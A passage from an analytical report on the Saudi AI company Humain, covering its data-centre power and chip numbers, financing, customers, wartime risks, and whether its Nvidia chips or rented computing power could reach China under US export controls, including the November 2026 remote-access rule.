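- the 35,000 chips in the US authorisation would need about 109 MW;
- 600,000 chips would need about 1.9 GW;
- the 35 MW planned for the Nvidia cloud would hold about 11,000.

The first result is well above the 70 MW that Soliman's rule of thumb gives, and the true figure could be higher. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) reports that Japan's Noetra consortium plans to put 27,500 Rubin GPUs in a 140 MW site, which is about 5.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the authorised chips would need about 178 MW and the 600,000 about 3 GW, though the Japanese figure may include cooling and other equipment that Humain's leaves out.

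The chip counts are also ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs and a conventional processor, but people often use it loosely for one GPU. If the Commerce Department meant the module, the authorisation covers 70,000 GPUs and about 218 MW, twice the figures if it meant single GPUs. If Humain's 600,000 "units" were also modules, they would need about 3.7 GW. The 35 MW cloud would still hold about 11,000 GPUs, but they would count as only about 5,600 GB300s.

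Humain has not said whether the 84 MW is on top of its earlier plans, but much of it appears not to be. The 1.1 MW already running, the 14 MW of B300s and the 20 MW of Rubin chips for Humain's cloud add up to exactly 35.1 MW, the target Humain had announced weeks earlier. If the B300s and Rubin chips were part of that target, the only new capacity in October was the 50 MW for the American customer.

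The October plan may also exceed the existing US authorisation, which appears to limit total computing power. A Rubin GPU is faster than a B300, so it could use more of the allowance. If the allowance is 35,000 GPUs, 29,000 remain after the 6,000 B300s, and the plan includes 21,000 Rubin GPUs. It would exceed the limit if officials counted each Rubin GPU as more than about 1.4 B300s, or about 3 if the allowance is actually 70,000. The American customer might get its own licence, which would leave more of the allowance for Humain.

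### Is the 2030 target 1.9 GW or 3 GW?

Humain has used both figures. In September 2026, Hancock gave the company's goal as 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, the PIF and Aramco statement gave it as 3 GW by 2030. Neither owner explained the difference.

Humain may have raised its target when Aramco brought in money and computing assets, or the two figures may measure different things. A data centre needs power for cooling and other equipment as well as for its computers, and Infra asks the projects it finances to aim for total power of no more than 1.4 times what the computers use. At that ratio, 1.9 GW of computing would need about 2.7 GW in total, which would account for most of the gap. The 3 GW figure is more recent, but Humain has not explained it, so the change from 1.9 GW may not be growth.

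Humain's target for 2027 is harder to believe. The company began building a campus at Al Sa'ad, in east Riyadh, in March 2026 and has said that the first phase will deliver 1 GW in 2027, according to Middle East AI News. Its plans for chips are far smaller. The Nvidia systems come to about 85 MW, the next AMD phase to at most 250 MW and a customer's planned share of a site at Neom to at most 50 MW. Even with all of Qualcomm's 200 MW, the total is less than 600 MW. AWS and xAI could fill some of the gap, but Al Sa'ad is more likely to have a gigawatt of buildings and power connections in 2027 than a gigawatt of working GPUs.

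### Paying for it

Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash is the largest sum that Humain's owners have publicly committed this year. On 8 November 2026, Humain also signed two loans with Infra worth up to $667 million in total. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes one loan of up to $293 million for GPUs using about 25 MW, and another of up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW of computing. The two loans account for a little over half of the financing framework announced in January, which SpaceDaily described as non-binding and worth up to $1.2 billion. Neither Humain nor Infra has said how much Humain has drawn.

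The GPU loan implies a price of roughly $11.7 million per megawatt. At that price, Aramco's cash would equip about 220 MW, and chips for the 2030 targets would cost about $22 billion for 1.9 GW or $35 billion for 3 GW. These costs are probably underestimates, since the loan may not cover all the hardware and Humain must also pay for buildings. Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm, estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if developers deliver only about half the capacity they have announced.

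PIF is unlikely to pay for most of this. Martin's *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (2026) reports that PIF has been pressing the companies it created to rely less on state money during a cash squeeze. Humain therefore wants to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) noted that it had set no definite timetable or size for the offering. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would lower the cost of debt but put Humain before public investors "mid-construction, with most of its capex still ahead of it".

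Before then, Humain hopes to raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data centre fund. That would be a better test of private confidence than the money it has raised so far, because Aramco and Infra are both controlled by the Saudi state, which is trying to spend less.

Humain is also spending on things other than data centres. According to vision2030.pages.dev, an anonymous website, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026 and later received SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought the company. If that is right, Humain spent more on one American developer than Aramco is contributing in cash this year. The stake may help secure xAI as a tenant, but it doesn't fund infrastructure such as substations.

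### Power and customers

The Infra loans would pay for forty times as much grid capacity as GPU capacity. Substations and transmission lines take years to build, while GPUs lose value from the day they arrive, so it makes sense to have the power ready first. But Humain risks building the connections and then not finding enough chips or customers to use them.

Humain's best evidence of demand is that customers were using more than 90% of its Nvidia cloud at launch. But the cloud has only 1.1 MW of capacity, which a single company or government department could fill. One of the first customers was the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses the service for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. The high usage shows that Humain can run a working service, which matters for a company launched in 2025, but it is very weak evidence that customers will rent a gigawatt. Middle East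 AI News nevertheless took it as confirmation that demand exceeds supply.

The larger foreign customers have not fully committed. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement in October for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The site should start operating in phases from the last quarter of 2027. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt are building 100 MW there, out of 360 MW planned for the first phase, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt* (2026). The unnamed American customer's 50 MW also depends on a final agreement. Together, the two customers would use about 5% of the 1.9 GW target.

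Infra's lending rules should somewhat limit building without committed customers. A project must have at least half its capacity under contract or "in advanced negotiation" when the financing closes, though some of those negotiations may not lead to contracts.

Humain is also trying to create demand for its data centres. It plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. The fund could bring in real tenants, but investors should discount revenue from customers that pay with money Humain invested in them.

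### The war and the Gulf's data centres

In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. Hancock calls these the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centres. AWS had to move customers' work to other regions and warned that recovery would be "prolonged".

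In an attack like that, a Saudi operator has to offer its customers capacity elsewhere. A company training a model can save its progress and resume later, though it loses time, but a bank or government ministry running a live service needs that capacity immediately. AWS had other regions to use. Humain has far less backup capacity, and concentrating several gigawatts at Al Sa'ad would make the problem worse. Customers that want their data to stay in Saudi Arabia would be hardest to move. Oxagon is farther from Iran than Riyadh or Dammam, but it is still within range of the Houthis in Yemen, who have fired missiles as far as Israel.

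Humain told Bloomberg in September that its timeline was on track despite the war, and AMD said the same of the 1 GW target for its joint venture with Humain. After the strikes, Humain and DataVolt started construction at Oxagon and Nebius signed its preliminary agreement, which gives these claims some support. Neither event shows that customers will accept the risk over a long contract, because a preliminary agreement is easy to leave.

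The company also publishes so few interim figures that it is hard to tell whether it is on track for a target four years away. The 50 MW for the American customer, due in June 2027, is the first large deployment with both a foreign tenant and a date that outsiders can check.

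## Could the chips or their computing power reach China?

A Chinese company would find it much easier to rent Humain's GPUs than to obtain the chips themselves. Critics of Gulf chip sales often call both "diversion", and some also use the word for leaks of technical knowledge, but each risk needs a different safeguard.

### Smuggling, renting and leaking

To smuggle chips out of Saudi Arabia, someone would have to take servers from the supply chain or the data centre, export them and find a buyer in China who could install them. Removing servers from a large, known site would be hard to hide. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in 72-GPU racks, which weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling. Removing a rack would leave an obvious gap and reduce the site's power use. The main safeguard is to check serial numbers against delivery records on the day the chips arrive and again later.

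Renting is simpler because the customer only has to open an account, pay and send its work over the network. An inspector in the server hall would see nothing unusual. The operator knows how many GPUs each customer rents, because it bills for them, but it may not know who ultimately owns the customer or what the customer is computing. To guard against misuse, the operator can check ownership before opening the account and keep usage records that officials can examine. This is harder with prospective Humain customers such as Nebius and Together AI, which have customers of their own. Humain could know Nebius well and still know little about who is using the chips.

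The third risk is that an employee or partner passes on something learned or copied at the site. Using a GB300 doesn't teach anyone how to manufacture one, and engineers at Alibaba and Tencent already know how to run large clusters. An American tenant's trained model would be much more valuable than this kind of know-how. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit on a few storage drives, and a thief could copy them without removing any hardware. The defences are ordinary security measures, such as vetting staff, restricting and logging access, and keeping out network equipment from distrusted suppliers. Export law now offers less protection because the November 2026 rule removed the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster noted.

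How much a leak would matter depends on what China can buy legally. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing them case by case if they met certain conditions. By November, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). The GB300s authorised for Humain are well above the H200 class, so access to them would still be valuable to a Chinese developer.

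### Saudi Arabia's ties to China

Kahn (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* that some national security experts had the same worry about Humain as Biden administration officials had about the UAE's G42, whose Chinese connections held up its chip deliveries. The reasons he gave were that Saudi Arabia has defence technology transfer agreements with China and that Saudi companies, including Aramco, have been open about using Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's.

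Aramco's use of DeepSeek's models is weak evidence that the chips or their computing power could reach China. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so Aramco can run them on its own servers without giving DeepSeek any computing power or data. Using them does show that Aramco is comfortable with Chinese AI, which matters more now that Aramco owns 49% of Humain.

Aramco's investments are a better reason for concern. In May 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, an Aramco venture fund, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Sharing an investor with Humain doesn't give Zhipu access to Humain's computing power. But Aramco had a financial interest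 in a company that needs the chips Humain is buying, and BIS could reasonably ask whether it still does.

Chinese suppliers are also well established in the kingdom. Alibaba's cloud division and the Saudi telecoms group stc launched a joint cloud company in 2022, and Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in September 2023. Humain is linked to stc through a planned venture with its subsidiary center3. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, since telecoms companies commonly work with both American and Chinese suppliers, but it means that keeping Humain's sites separate will take deliberate effort.

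Saudi research ties with China predate Humain. In October 2023 the Financial Times reported that King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), near Jeddah, had built an Arabic language model called AceGPT with the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Some people at KAUST feared that the university would lose access to American chips because of such work. On defence, CNN reported in December 2021 that American intelligence agencies believed Saudi Arabia was making ballistic missiles with Chinese help. That makes it harder for Riyadh to argue that its place in Country Group D:4, the US export-control category for missile concerns, is out of date.

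This shows that Chinese companies could easily find a Saudi partner, but not that they have used Humain's chips.

### What Riyadh has promised

Saudi officials have said for some time that they would choose the United States over China if they had to. In May 2024 Amit Midha, who then ran Alat, a PIF company that makes electronics, told Bloomberg that the company would divest from China if Washington asked. Later that month Alat agreed to invest $2 billion in Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker. The deal was consistent with Midha's promise to divest only on request, but it suggests that Riyadh will keep its Chinese partners until Washington objects.

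*Buying a brain*, published in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla the month after the crown prince's White House visit, gives the fullest account of the assurances on chips. It reports that Riyadh tried to persuade Washington that the chips would not end up in China, that the negotiators discussed American monitoring inside Saudi sites, and that the United States "explicitly prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres". Saudi Arabia accepted safeguards but rejected any arrangement it thought compromised its technological sovereignty.

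Al Majalla gives no source for the equipment ban, and the Commerce Department has not published the conditions, so the ban is plausible but unconfirmed. The magazine also describes American companies managing the Gulf's data centres, which fits Humain poorly because Humain sells its own cloud service. If the ban exists, it mainly protects against spying through network hardware. It would not stop a Chinese customer from renting American chips connected by American switches.

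G42 went further in public, saying in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware. By early 2024, its investment arm had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Humain is new and may have had no Chinese equipment to remove, but its owners, Aramco and PIF, are older, and neither appears to have announced a comparable break.

### No known case of diversion from Saudi Arabia

There appears to be no public case of AI chips being diverted from Saudi Arabia to China. This is mildly reassuring at best, since Humain's first Nvidia chips arrived less than a year ago and few are known to be running.

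Humain has also had its chips for less time than suspected diversion cases elsewhere have taken to become public. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was one of Nvidia's larger customers until Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS put the company on the Entity List only in November 2026, after US investigators had spent more than a year looking into whether it had sent chips to China. Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion through their country since April 2025 (The Straits Times, *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025*, 2026). If someone had diverted chips from Riyadh last spring, the public might well not know yet.

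Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS listed Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion had occurred. The Justice Department's criminal inquiry may establish more.

In October 2026 US authorities arrested a California man accused of using false documents to smuggle $300 million of servers to China, according to Arab News' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of $300m worth of computer servers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. These may be the same case, since the two figures imply a price of about $327,000 per server, which is believable for one with eight advanced GPUs. If so, the shipments held roughly 7,300 GPUs, about a fifth as many as Humain's authorisation covers.

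The buyers and middlemen vary. Some buyers were universities already under US restrictions, according to Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026). A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies inside the United States had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). So a friendly location offers little protection by itself. Unlike most of these companies, Humain is a prominent state company with one main source of permissions, and it would lose far more from being caught than a small trading firm would. That should make deliberate smuggling by Humain unlikely, but it is less of a safeguard against Humain choosing customers carelessly.

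American enforcement is limited. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025 and contrasts the sums involved with the small budget of BIS, the agency responsible. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for all its work in fiscal year 2024, less than the value of the servers in the California case. BIS therefore relies heavily on sellers to check their customers, but US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks, according to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

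Politics can delay enforcement too. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that "commerce has the pen". Commerce also decides what happens to Humain, whose owner has promised far larger investments in the United States than Megaspeed could.

### The control on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

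The US already controlled chip purchases. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that its 2023 licence requirement covers companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some exporters had thought the requirement lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh therefore needed a licence to receive GB300s, but it could still rent them from a Saudi company. The guidance also let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

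The interim final rule of 19 November brings controls on renting computing power much closer to those on buying chips. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that supply a "significant" volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, which includes China. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to such a data centre. If a data centre later starts supplying that much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs the licence instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

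"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses to decide whether a chip needs a licence. Operators must add up the capacity of linked data centres, so dividing a customer's work between sites does not avoid the threshold. Nvidia rates a GB300 GPU at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 60,000. About 200 of these GPUs, or just under three racks, would therefore reach the threshold, compared with at least 572 H200-class chips.

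Two hundred GPUs is a small part of a gigawatt campus but enough to do serious work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, an Nvidia chip made for China. A GB300 GPU is roughly 2.5 times as fast at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 200 of them could do that much computation in about eight months. The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, so a customer can still do a lot of computation below it by running the chips for longer. However, developers now use far more computing power for their best models than DeepSeek used for V3.

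Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must also investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so an operator cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption depends on how the chips are used, and the same GPUs can train a language model. An operator would have to keep checking what its customer was running without reading the customer's private data.

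### A Chinese-owned customer in Riyadh

Suppose a software company registered in Riyadh, with a parent in Shenzhen, asks Humain for 1,000 GB300 GPUs to train a language model. The rule depends on where the ultimate parent is, so the Saudi registration makes no difference. The order is about 60 million units, five times the threshold. If the chips are already in Humain's data centre, Humain needs a licence before providing the service. If Humain is ordering new chips for this customer and its supplier knows that, the supplier needs a licence that covers this use.

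If the company ordered 100 GPUs, the total would be about 6 million units and the remote-access provision would not require a licence. Humain's unpublished licence conditions might still forbid the order. A Chinese shopping app could rent all 1,000 GPUs under the exemption if it used them only for product recommendations.

The same test applies if a European cloud company rents the GPUs from Humain and passes them on to the Shenzhen group, because the rule covers indirect access. Humain would need a contract requiring the cloud company to identify its large customers and let someone check that information. TradeArabia reports that Humain's AMD system serves customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", so this issue may already be arising.

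Any data centre that was providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may face restrictions on future exports. BIS will also consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules. Riyadh has been lobbying for a higher status, so it has a strong reason to make Humain comply.

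The rule could still change, since the public can comment until January. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A lower threshold would cover more training work but also require licences for many ordinary business customers.

### What would settle the dispute

An independent audit of serial numbers could settle most of the argument about smuggling if the auditor published the totals and any discrepancies. Megaspeed announced an inventory audit of its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware, but only after it came under investigation. Humain could commission one now, while it has few chips and an audit would be cheap.

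Location checks would cover the time between audits. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Humain could agree to run the software on every GPU and share the results with BIS, without waiting for Congress to pass the Chip Security Act.

Resolving the remote-access dispute requires information about customers, and Humain has disclosed little, not even the name of the American customer in its October plan with Nvidia. Humain can fairly withhold names for commercial reasons, but it could publish each country's share of its GPU-hours, based on where the customer's ultimate parent is located, and have an auditor check the figures against billing records. Cloud companies that resell the capacity would have to report their own large customers in the same way. If the Chinese share were close to zero, critics would have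 to base their case on the harder problem of leaks by staff and partners. If it were large, BIS would need to explain which licences allowed it.
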